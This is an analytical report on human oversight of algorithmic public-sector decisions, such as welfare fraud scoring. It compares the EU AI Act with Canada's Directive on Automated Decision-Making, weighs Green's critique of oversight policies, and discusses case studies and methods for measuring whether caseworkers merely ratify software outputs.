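Article 26(2) makes the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support, as the commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* points out. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to keep any system logs they control for at least six months. An agency that develops its own software has the duties of both provider and deployer.

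The Act does not define "support" and, like the data protection tests, sets no minimum time for each case. If a caseworker had too little time to read the files, a regulator would have to argue that time is a form of support, or that the caseworker has little real authority without it.

These duties do not bind benefits agencies yet. The 2024 Act would have applied them to benefit systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for benefits, policing or border control. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The 2024 Act also gave public authorities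 until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's Directive requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places a system on one of four levels, before putting the system into use. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these points, questions about the system's impact for 52, and a single question about the type of decision for eight.

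Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people or keeping audit trails. The department may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score if it earns at least 80 per cent of these points (62 or more), and nothing if it earns fewer.

The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. The last two columns below give the rules as they stood before the Directive's latest revision, in June 2025.

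| Level | Score | Human involvement | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | Software may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | Software may decide alone | None |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | People intervene at specified points, and a person makes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | As for level III | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

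The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another official named by the deputy head, is responsible for the assessment. The Secretariat recommends that a multidisciplinary team complete it at the start of the design and again before launch, when the department must publish the result. The department therefore scores its own system, although it may have to produce documents to support its answers. For systems at level II or above, the department must also commission a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

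The scoring can make a system look safer than it is. If the team doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score, so a team that has never investigated a danger gets the same risk score for it as one that has ruled it out. The rule is strict for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm.

Surprisingly, the weights also mean that serious effects on people are not enough by themselves to require a person to make the final decision. A system with the maximum score for both its impact and its type of decision would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is only level II. In practice, such a system would probably score points elsewhere too, for instance for using personal data.

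### What the 2025 revision changed

The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main improvements as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire also became more detailed. An earlier version had 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards.

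The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and every human override, and use these records to find and correct faults. At levels I and II, software could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override it. At levels III and IV, a person would still make the final decision, and people would also have to review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness". The assistant deputy minister would approve systems at levels I and II, which had previously needed no approval. The adopted text does not follow the draft exactly.

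### One welfare-fraud system under both regimes

A benefits agency buys a machine-learning model that scores every claim for signs of fraud. When a score is high, the software proposes suspending the claimant's payments, and a caseworker approves or rejects the proposal.

In the EU, the system would be high-risk because it helps the agency decide whether to withdraw a benefit. The Act lets providers exempt some systems that do not materially influence a decision, but never those that profile people, as a fraud score does. In Canada, the system would be on level III if it scored 96 risk points, or 57 per cent, and got no deduction.

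| Task | EU AI Act | Canada's Directive, level III |
|---|---|---|
| Make overrides possible | Software company | Assistant deputy minister |
| Assess the risks before use | Company for the product, agency for claimants' fundamental rights | Assistant deputy minister |
| Review the system independently | No duty for this type of system | At least one qualified expert |
| Clear the system for use | Company declares that it complies | Deputy head |
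| Ensure that caseworkers are trained | Agency | Assistant deputy minister |
| Tell claimants about the software | Agency | Assistant deputy minister |
| Decide whether to suspend payments | No rule on who decides | A person |
| Check compliance | National supervisory authority | Treasury Board Secretariat |

The Canadian entries combine the pre-2025 Directive with the current assessment rules. Canada assigns most of the oversight work to one senior official, who can delegate it but remains responsible. The EU divides it between two organisations, and after a mistake each could blame the other. For example, the company might say it told the agency in its manual to allow 12 minutes per file, and the agency might reply that the screen never showed the claimant's letters. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a journal article from December 2024, points to the need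 for clearly assigned roles.

The regimes also differ on who decides. The AI Act requires that a person be able to override the software, but it has no general rule that a person must take the final decision. An EU agency that let the model suspend payments by itself would be more likely to violate Article 22 of the GDPR than the AI Act. Canada's Directive requires a human decision only at the two higher levels.

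That requirement can disappear without any change to the model. If the department earns 62 points for its safeguards, it deducts 15 per cent from the risk score, which falls from 96 to 81.6, or 48 per cent of the maximum. This puts the system on level II, where software may decide alone and, under the older rules, the deputy head did not have to approve the system. Good privacy protection and thorough consultation may well be valuable, but they do not help a claimant whose explanation nobody reads.

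### If the caseworker approves everything

Suppose the caseworker approves all 3,000 suspensions the model proposes in a year. If she could have understood and rejected them, the software company has probably not breached Article 14. The article requires the company to make oversight possible, but does not require the caseworker to exercise it.

Whether the agency has breached Article 26 depends on why she approves everything. If she has had no training, or her manager reprimands staff who reject proposals, the agency has failed to give her the competence or authority the Act requires. If she is well trained, has enough time and simply trusts the model, it is hard to find a breach. The agency could then present her as its safeguard although she corrects nothing, which is close to Green's criticism of oversight policies.

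Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. The overseer must understand the system, have the power to intervene, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, and share the aims of the oversight. The AI Act covers the first two fairly well. It touches on self-control through the duty on automation bias, but does little about a caseworker who doesn't share the aims of the oversight and mainly wants to clear her queue.

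In Canada, her conduct would not breach the rules at level I or II, because the department did not need her decision. At level III, the older text required a person to make the final decision but did not explain what that involved, so a department could argue that her approval was enough. The draft's requirement to review each output for accuracy and appropriateness would make that argument much harder, because approving an output without looking at it is not reviewing it. Any breach would be the department's, because the Directive places its duties on senior officials.

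A record of overrides, which the draft also proposed, would at least bring her 3,000 approvals to a manager's attention, but it wouldn't show whether they were wrong. EDPS's *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) mentions audits after the decision as another way to involve people. An auditor who reopened some of the suspended claims could find the letters she had missed.

### Evidence on compliance

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to benefits agencies until December 2027, so there can be no record yet of how agencies comply with them. For now there is mostly guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* that Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, based on the 2024 text of the Act. Enforcement against public bodies may be uneven, because the Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can be fined.

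Canada has several years of published assessments. One of them, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in Employment Insurance, gives a risk score of 30 and places the system on level I. The department therefore did not have to commission a peer review or notify claimants. Public Services and Procurement Canada gave one of its systems 54 points, reduced to 46 by what appears to be the 15 per cent deduction, and placed it on level II. Both assessments used an older version of the questionnaire. Published assessments show how departments rate their own systems, but the scores don't show whether the answers were right or how officials behave once the system is running.

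Das and colleagues studied this gap for Canada's visa sorting system, which the immigration department placed on level II. They compared the assessment and a published review by the National Research Council with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, yet applicants were still using one another's cases to work out how the process worked. The assessment presented the procedure as uniform, although applicants' experience of it depended partly on their nationality. It also did not adequately capture the harm of long waits. Das and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the questionnaire, which consists largely of predefined questions. Their study is good evidence that a department can publish everything the form requires and still leave out what matters most to applicants, but it was not designed to test whether the department had broken the Directive.

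The Directive is also limited to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Officers have used Chinook, the spreadsheet tool for visa applications, since 2018, so the immigration department's long delay in finishing its assessment of the tool is not necessarily a breach.

If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, and its framework provides for consequences for individuals as well as institutions. A claimant may find the Directive harder to use. Mabkhout argues that Canadian directives, including this one, help guide officials' discretion but are not legally binding. If so, a claimant whose payments stopped without the required human decision might have to show that stopping them was unfair or unreasonable under ordinary administrative law, and could use the breach of the Directive only as supporting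 evidence.

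## The view that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

If a caseworker approves every suspension a fraud model proposes, her agency may have broken no rule and can still call her its safeguard. Green, a public-policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring this kind of oversight can do harm. In his 2022 article on human oversight policies, he argues that people cannot do the checking these rules expect of them. He infers that the rules help governments justify systems they should not be using, and help agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the damage those systems cause.

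### Forty-one policy documents

Green examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, court decisions and official guidance. He grouped them by what they expect of the person involved. Because he gathered the documents himself rather than sampling from a complete list, the counts show which kinds of rule governments have tried, but not how common each kind is.

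The 20 documents in the largest group restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. An agency can satisfy the simplest of these rules by adding a person to the process, no matter what that person does.

Another 14 documents emphasise the official's discretion to depart from the software's output. Green discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, when sentencing offenders. The company behind COMPAS kept the program's method secret. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) quote the court's reasoning that COMPAS was "merely one tool" and that a judge could reject parts of its assessment.

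The remaining seven require meaningful human input, so the person must understand the system and be able to change the result. Green is no more confident in these. In a co-written Slate article, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he warned policymakers against presenting even "meaningful" involvement as an antidote to algorithmic harm.

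Crootof and colleagues cite the survey as evidence of more than forty such policies in the United States, but it also covers European law.

### Whether people can do the checking

Green's first claim rests on experiments and field studies in which people often failed to tell a system's good outputs from its bad ones, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. This undermines all three kinds of rule. For example, letting a judge depart from a risk score does not help if she departs from it in the wrong cases.

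The task is also awkward because an agency often buys a predictive system expecting it to outperform its staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green still held this view in February 2025, when he told the Financial Times that people predict such outcomes poorly and asked why they should be any better at judging a machine's predictions (Hindi 2025, in *Green*, a university news item). He also said that reviewers often have many cases and little time. The newspaper was discussing automated systems such as Gmail's spam filter, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), but his point applies equally to benefits.

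Green's reasoning does not apply to every kind of mistake. A caseworker who is bad at predicting fraud may still notice a letter explaining that an employer paid two months' wages at once. She can catch the mistake without predicting better than the model, because she has a fact that the model lacks. Green's reasoning is strongest where the reviewer has the same data as the software and must predict the same unknown outcome, as a judge does when estimating whether a defendant will reoffend.

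Crootof and colleagues report that an audit of MiDAS, the fraud detection system used by Michigan's unemployment agency, found that 93 per cent of fraud findings made without human review were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the reviewers helped. Even if they did halve the errors, more than four in ten of the fraud findings they reviewed were still false. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

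The wider evidence is less bleak than Green's conclusion. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* mentions promising cases in which oversight reduced the risks, although it calls the overall effect uncertain and notes that people sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs. This supports the claim that oversight is unreliable, but not that it never works. Unreliability is enough for Green's objection to laws that assume oversight will succeed.

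### From failed checks to bad systems

Green's second claim is that governments use the assumption that somebody is checking to justify flawed systems. One of his examples is Austria's public employment service, which developed a model to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and planned to use the estimates in deciding what help to offer them. The model gave women lower scores than otherwise identical men, and lowered the scores of women with caring duties further. The service defended it by saying that caseworkers would have the final say. People who accept this defence have less reason to ask whether a public service should use such a model at all.

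Detroit, another of his examples, shows how blame can shift from the people who choose a system to those who use it. In January 2020 the city's police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched him to footage from a shop. The police chief later blamed sloppy investigative work. That criticism was fair, since detectives had done little to confirm the match, but it left out the people who had chosen the software and decided how detectives could use it.

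An oversight rule that produces bad checking is harmful only if the rule, or people's faith in it, leads an agency to use a system it would otherwise have rejected or keep one it would otherwise have dropped. If the Austrian service would have introduced its model anyway, a requirement to involve caseworkers may have achieved nothing, but it did not cause the model to be used. Green shows that officials and judges cite the human's role when they defend a system, which is good evidence of how they justify their choices but weaker evidence of why they made them. A survey of policy documents cannot show how many systems agencies would have abandoned without the rules. A researcher could investigate this by comparing what similar agencies bought before and after an oversight rule took effect.

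The argument also assumes that a human's presence reassures people. A study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, offers some support for this. People thought a legal decision was less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. However, they cared far more about whether the data had been collected for that decision or pieced together by an outside company. A human signature may therefore reassure the public less than Green's argument suggests, although it could still satisfy a court.

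A failed check also matters little if the system rarely needs one. A clerk who approves correctly calculated child benefit without looking wastes her time but does not conceal a bad system. Green needs separate evidence that a particular system is faulty or unsuitable before he can say that the clerk's presence legitimises something wrong. The claim about blame also depends on what happens after a mistake. Detroit's police chief blamed his investigators, while the Dutch state accepted liability for its student fraud checks.

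Crootof and colleagues mention the legitimation argument only in a footnote, as an example of a side effect that a human role may have. Seen this way, legitimation is a drawback to weigh against whatever good the person does. Green gives the argument much more weight, and he is surely right to do so for a system as inaccurate as MiDAS.

### A written case, then public approval

Green proposes that institutional oversight replace human oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why using one is appropriate for the decision. It would also need empirical evidence that any human role it proposes will work, and would have to run experiments if none existed. The public would then review the agency's justification, and the agency could use the system only after democratic approval.

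Suppose a benefits agency wants a model that finds claimants who may have been overpaid and proposes suspending their payments, with a caseworker approving or rejecting each proposal. The agency's report would first have to examine the decision being made. If the benefit depends only on income, a direct comparison with payroll records might be simpler and fairer than a model. If it depends on whether two people live as a couple, patterns in other people's files may reveal little about a particular household.

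If the agency still wants the model, it must test the caseworkers. It selects 400 old files in which the model would have proposed a suspension and a thorough investigation later established the truth. The proposal was right in 300 of them and wrong in 100. The agency mixes these files into the normal queue so that the caseworkers take no more care than usual.

In the first trial, caseworkers have three minutes per file and see only the model's proposal and the income figure. The agency then redesigns the job, and a second group reviews the same files. These caseworkers get 12 minutes per file and the claimant's letters, and they record their own view before they see the proposal.

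| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected, out of 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Correct proposals rejected, out of 300 | 15 | 15 |
| Share of approved suspensions that are wrong | 22% | 10% |
| Review time for 40,000 proposals a year | 2,000 hours | 8,000 hours |

Without any review, 25 per cent of the suspensions would be wrong, so the first design achieves almost nothing. It would still have let the agency say that a person decides every case. The second design is much better. If the year's 40,000 proposals resemble the sample, it prevents 5,000 more wrongful suspensions than the first. It takes 6,000 extra hours, or 72 minutes for each additional wrongful suspension prevented.

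The report then goes to the public and, say, a parliamentary committee. Even the better design would wrongly stop about 3,000 people's payments a year, and the trial cannot determine whether that is acceptable. A claimants' organisation might argue that payments should continue until the person has had a chance to reply. The committee could approve the system on that condition, ask for another trial or refuse. American cities such as Oakland and Seattle have a similar procedure for police surveillance technology, which generally needs the city council's approval.

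### Improve the job or abolish it

Crootof and colleagues draw a different lesson from the failures that trouble Green. They describe a trap in which policymakers respond to a weakness in an algorithm by adding a human, even though combining person and machine creates problems of its own. They want regulators to decide what role the person should play and then regulate the whole arrangement, including the technology, the staff and the organisation. Their models are the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

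Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take a similar approach, using their conditions for effective oversight to suggest improvements to the AI Act proposal. The EDPS attributes many failures of oversight to inadequate implementation or a lack of control over the system. On this view, if hurried caseworkers miss errors, the agency should redesign their job before it stops relying on them for oversight.

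Green doubts that better design will make most oversight work, because common remedies such as training and explanations of the software's output have not reliably solved the problem. His proposal still allows exceptions, so the imaginary agency could present the results of its second trial as evidence that the human role works. He and the advocates of better design mainly disagree about the starting assumption, since Green would keep the system out of use until the agency had produced that evidence. This seems right for suspending someone's income, because claimants would otherwise bear the consequences of the agency's experiments with job design.

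His evidence could also be used to argue for full automation, a conclusion he rejects. If reviewers seldom improve the results, an agency might do better to let the software decide and spend the 8,000 hours on appeals. The In-Mind article gives this argument some support, reporting that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. The argument is convincing for a benefit that depends on facts in a reliable register, such as Norwegian child benefit. But the reviewers' failure to catch mistakes does not prove that the software makes few of them, and in Michigan the findings that nobody had reviewed were the worst.

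A more difficult version of this argument is that an agency barred from using a flawed model usually continues with officials who also make mistakes. Suppose officials working alone would wrongly suspend 5,000 people a year, and the model with the second design 3,000. Refusing approval because the model makes mistakes would then leave 2,000 more people a year wrongly without money. The written justification Green proposes would need to include this comparison, with the same standard of evidence for both procedures. Otherwise the approval process would favour whatever the agency was already doing.

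### Public votes and someone to appeal to

A committee can approve a system without thinking about it, just as a caseworker can approve the system's output. Green admits that public participation remains "an open challenge". The Dutch parliament approved the automation of student grants piece by piece without debating the result, and Canada's published assessment of its visa sorting system omitted much of the harm caused by long waits.

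Green's argument about legitimation also applies to his own remedy. A bad system that an elected committee has approved may be harder to challenge than one that a clerk signs off, because its defenders can say that the public agreed to it. Poor claimants are also less likely than a software vendor to have the time and expertise to comment on a technical report. One clear advantage of his remedy is that the committee can reject the system itself, whereas a caseworker can only reject its proposals one by one. Politicians who voted for the system would also find it harder to blame the caseworker. The power to reject a system only helps if the committee is willing to use it, so it would be sensible to try the procedure on a few systems and see how often it changes or stops one.

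Defenders of human involvement have a further reply, which does not depend on accuracy. If a named official made the decision, a claimant can tell that official about the double wage, and the official owes her a reason. Crootof and colleagues distinguish several roles for a human besides correcting mistakes, including justifying decisions and respecting people's dignity. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) come closest to developing this reply in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, arguing that human intervention lets citizens contest decisions and keeps organisations responsible for them.

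Most officials who approve a machine's output offer claimants very little of this. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that such an official is invisible to those affected, because the GDPR gives them no right to be told about her or to contact her. Even if she writes to the claimant, she may not know why the software proposed the suspension. Crootof and colleagues say that her explanation would then be little more than a rationalisation.

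The reply is a good argument for giving claimants access to an official who can hear them and reverse the decision. An agency could offer that whether or not another official had approved the suspension first, so the reply does little to defend the approval. Lazcoz and de Hert don't think human intervention is enough. They want organisations to assess that intervention in a data protection impact assessment, both before introducing it and for as long as the system is in use. This is close to Green's demand for evidence, but it doesn't include a public vote.

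### Changes in the law since 2022

Green wrote before the SCHUFA ruling and before Britain put meaningful human involvement into statute. These changes make it harder for an agency to present an automated decision as a human one by adding a clerk, so they answer part of his complaint about the largest group of policies. They don't address the problem of officials who try to check the output and fail.

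The AI Act was still a proposal when Green wrote, and its requirements for overseers' competence and support do not yet bind benefits agencies. Critics have continued to make his point about the Act. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the Act assumes systems are designed in a way that makes oversight effective. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the Act expects overseers to have almost superhuman abilities and may turn oversight into "an empty shell". *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* finds that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the overseer's place in the organisation.

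Some of the newer duties resemble Green's first stage. Under the AI Act, a public authority must assess the risks to fundamental rights before it uses a high-risk system. Canada's Directive goes further in some respects by requiring published assessments and, at the highest impact level, ministerial approval. But ministers can give that approval without the public review Green wants, and few systems are likely to reach the level that requires ministerial approval.

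American legislators are still writing the kind of rule that Green criticised. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* reviews such bills and finds a confusing range of requirements. Some forbid businesses to rely "solely" on AI, some require a human "final" decision-maker, and others require "oversight", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". It can be unclear whether the person should make the original decision or only hear an appeal.

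Neither the AI Act nor Canada's Directive expressly requires an agency to test whether its own caseworkers can catch the software's mistakes. The benefits agency could have trained its staff, completed its assessment and introduced the first design without finding out that its caseworkers missed 80 of every 100 wrong proposals.

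## Whether officials decide or ratify, and how to measure it

An official ratifies a machine's output when she approves it without forming her own view of the case. Wagner suspects that this is common, and Green doubts that officials would catch many of the machine's mistakes even if they tried. Researchers have looked for evidence by reading case files, counting overrides and running experiments.

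### Draft decisions in a Dutch welfare office

Bovens and Zouridis based their doubts about screen-level agencies on *Expert system support and juridical quality* (Groothuis and Svensson, 2000), a study of a Dutch municipality's decisions on general assistance, a welfare benefit. Officials there entered each applicant's details into an expert system, which drafted an advisory report and the text of the decision. They could edit the drafts or print them unchanged.

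Groothuis (2006), in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*, reports that researchers drew 30 decisions at random from the 1,145 that the municipality made on first applications in 1999. They compared each file with a checklist of legal requirements and found 25 errors.

| Support from the system for the task | Errors in content | Errors in wording | Errors in procedure | Total |
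|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The 16 errors in the middle row look very much like ratification. In 11 of them, the draft gave inadequate reasons, such as a calculation with important steps missing, and the official left it unchanged. In the other five, the system drafted the text imposing a sanction, and the official did not consider the circumstances listed in the statute, as he was required to do.

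However, the table gives the number of errors in each row but not the number of tasks. If most tasks were only partly supported, most errors would fall in that row even if officials were equally careful on every task. The sample is also small, and a file can't show whether an official trusted the draft or was in a hurry.

In her other case study, Groothuis examined 200 of the roughly one million decisions on housing assistance that a ministry's expert system produced in a year, three-quarters of them without any human involvement. She found 21 errors, none in the content of a decision. But 19 of them arose in tasks that the system fully supported, mostly because its standard paragraphs left out part of the reasoning. The housing rules left no room for judgment, unlike the rules on sanctions, so the two studies together don't show that removing officials improves decisions.

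### Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories by "employment potential". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, explain that the software calculated the category from 24 items. Eight came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the lowest category, and most of them were offered no help.

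Counsellors could change the category, but they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Of all counsellors, 49.3 per cent had used the option at least once, so many knew how. To change a category, a counsellor had to spend time typing a justification, which the ministry might check. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff mostly lacked time to consider the result in detail, and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

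The shortage of time is plausible given the workload. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less.

In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Counsellors still seldom overrode the software. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that policy and organisational factors discouraged counsellors from disagreeing openly, and that counsellors also worked around the software without visibly correcting it.

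Counsellors used these workarounds before the software produced a result, as the Ontario caseworkers did when they chose their entries. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" if the person's main problem was having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another workaround was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest category whatever the score. The 99.42 per cent agreement therefore includes decisions by counsellors who had no time to think, were afraid to object or had already influenced the result.

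More overrides would not necessarily have helped the unemployed. Training materials told counsellors they could change an unemployed person's category if they sensed a mismatch between the person's attitude and answers, which invited them to act on suspicion.

Practice also varied between offices. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's result was final in many areas, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a mixed-methods study of the same system, groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The government decided to abolish the profiling by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which data the system used.

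### Advice that confirms what people already think

Experiments can separate some of the motives mixed together in the Polish figures. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by giving participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about her. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to machines in particular, the first group should have followed the prediction more often, but it did not. The study had 605 participants, and a second study with 904 produced the same result.

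The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence: following advice when it fits a stereotype. They did not find it in their third study, of 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently exposed discrimination by the Dutch tax authority, had made civil servants more alert to bias. That is plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence in this research still does not come from officials.

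The design can miss quasi-automation because it only tests whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert. An official who signs whatever she is given would follow both equally and so show no automation bias by this measure.

In another experiment, reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen showed 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. Some recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition and others went against it, and only some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition. Explanations did not affect their trust.

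An officer who rejects advice that contradicts her experience is not ratifying it, so the result counts against the idea that officials follow machines blindly. But it also suggests that officers will correct the software only where their intuition is better, and will not object when they and the software wrongly suspect the same neighbourhood.

Better explanations may not solve this. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compares text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system, with retired police officers and lay people as participants. The combined explanation increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. No explanation helped participants trust the system only as far as it deserved.

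Participants in such experiments have no queue of cases and no supervisor who might question an override, so the results are weak evidence of how often officials ratify under pressure. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a more realistic test, at an American hotline for reports of child maltreatment where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval.

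This is probably the best evidence that officials can exercise real judgement alongside a machine. Hotline staff could hear what the caller alleged and look up the family's records, so they had something to compare with the score. A Polish counsellor had only a few minutes and no independent measure of "employment potential". This difference in what the officials knew may explain their behaviour better than any general tendency to trust or distrust computers.

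Few studies have yet examined officials who work with language models. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion (reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is more accurate) at the US Military Academy and among the public, but findings about future army officers may not apply to benefit caseworkers. The nearest precedent for a caseworker reviewing a language model's draft may be the Dutch welfare officials who left inadequate reasons uncorrected in 11 draft decisions. Overrides would also be harder to count with a language model, since a caseworker might approve the outcome but rewrite half the reasons.

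### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

Agencies can easily count how often officials accept the machine's output, but they learn very little from the count. Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer who overrides exactly those 200 has the same acceptance rate as one who overrides 200 at random. But because only 2 per cent of the software's decisions are wrong, the second reviewer will correct about four mistakes and reverse about 196 sound decisions.

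| | Overrides only the errors | Overrides at random | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 4 | 0 |
| Sound decisions spoiled | 0 | 196 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | 392 | 200 |

The first two reviewers have the same agreement rate, although the first is perfect and the second nearly doubles the number of mistakes. Citizens would be better off with the third reviewer, who does nothing, than with the second. A manager who set a 2 per cent override target could not tell which kind of reviewer she had, and might well encourage the second.

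A little algebra shows what is missing. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of sound decisions that she overrides. Her agreement rate is then

1 − *eh* − (1 − *e*)*f*

The agency knows the agreement rate, but many combinations of *h* and *f* produce the same rate. The perfect reviewer has *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, while the random reviewer has *h* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.02.

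The two shares also determine whether the review reduces the number of mistakes, which it does only if *eh* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a sound one. If she catches half the errors, she must override no more than about 1 per cent of the sound decisions. If the software were wrong in a quarter of cases, she would only need to be more than three times as likely to override a wrong decision as a sound one. Improving on an accurate system is therefore much harder than improving on a poor one. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but an agency might reasonably accept several overpayments to avoid one wrongful suspension.

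### Finding out whether she decides

To estimate *h* and *f*, an agency has to know which of the software's decisions were wrong. It could thoroughly investigate a random sample of finished cases, but when errors are rare this takes many hours and finds few of them. If 2 per cent of the software's decisions were wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about 10 errors and, at two hours per case, take 1,000 hours to check. If the reviewer had caught five of the 10, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 19 and 81 per cent. Successful appeals are an easier way to find errors, but they leave out those that people did not notice or did not have the energy to contest.

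Planting errors is more efficient. The agency mixes files with known answers into the queue, as in the trial of caseworkers described with Green's proposal. With 100 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 50 probably has a true rate between 40 and 60 per cent, and at 12 minutes each the files take only 20 hours to review. The agency also needs to plant sound proposals, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. But the test covers only errors that someone thought to plant, so staff may catch an income with an extra zero and still miss the subtle mistakes that the software really makes. They may also resent the test, or become unusually careful if they know it is under way. The agency must also ensure that no planted decision reaches a real claimant.

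Another method is to have the official record her own judgement before she sees the output. Suppose she does this for 1,000 files and disagrees with the software in 150 of them. After seeing its output, she changes her mind in 140 of those. Her final agreement rate is 99 per cent, which looks like ratification, but in 850 cases she reached the same answer independently. Whether she gives way too easily depends on the 140 changes. She was sensible to follow the software if it was right in most of them, but not if it was right in only half.

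This reduces the number of files that need a thorough investigation from 1,000 to 150, although it misses cases in which she and the software made the same mistake. But she has to read every file properly. If that takes 12 minutes instead of three, 1,000 files need an extra 150 hours, so an agency would probably use the method on a sample. The agency also needs to check that she takes the first judgement seriously, because an official who knows the output will follow may enter a hasty guess and then correct it.

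Time per case is easy to measure because the software can log it. A very short time can show that an official did not consider the case, as when she spends 40 seconds on a file that takes 12 minutes to read. A long time shows much less, since she may have left the file open while she answered the telephone. Experienced officials also read faster, so the same time can mean different things for different officials. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can increase overreliance, so short times are a reason for concern even where the agreement rate seems acceptable.

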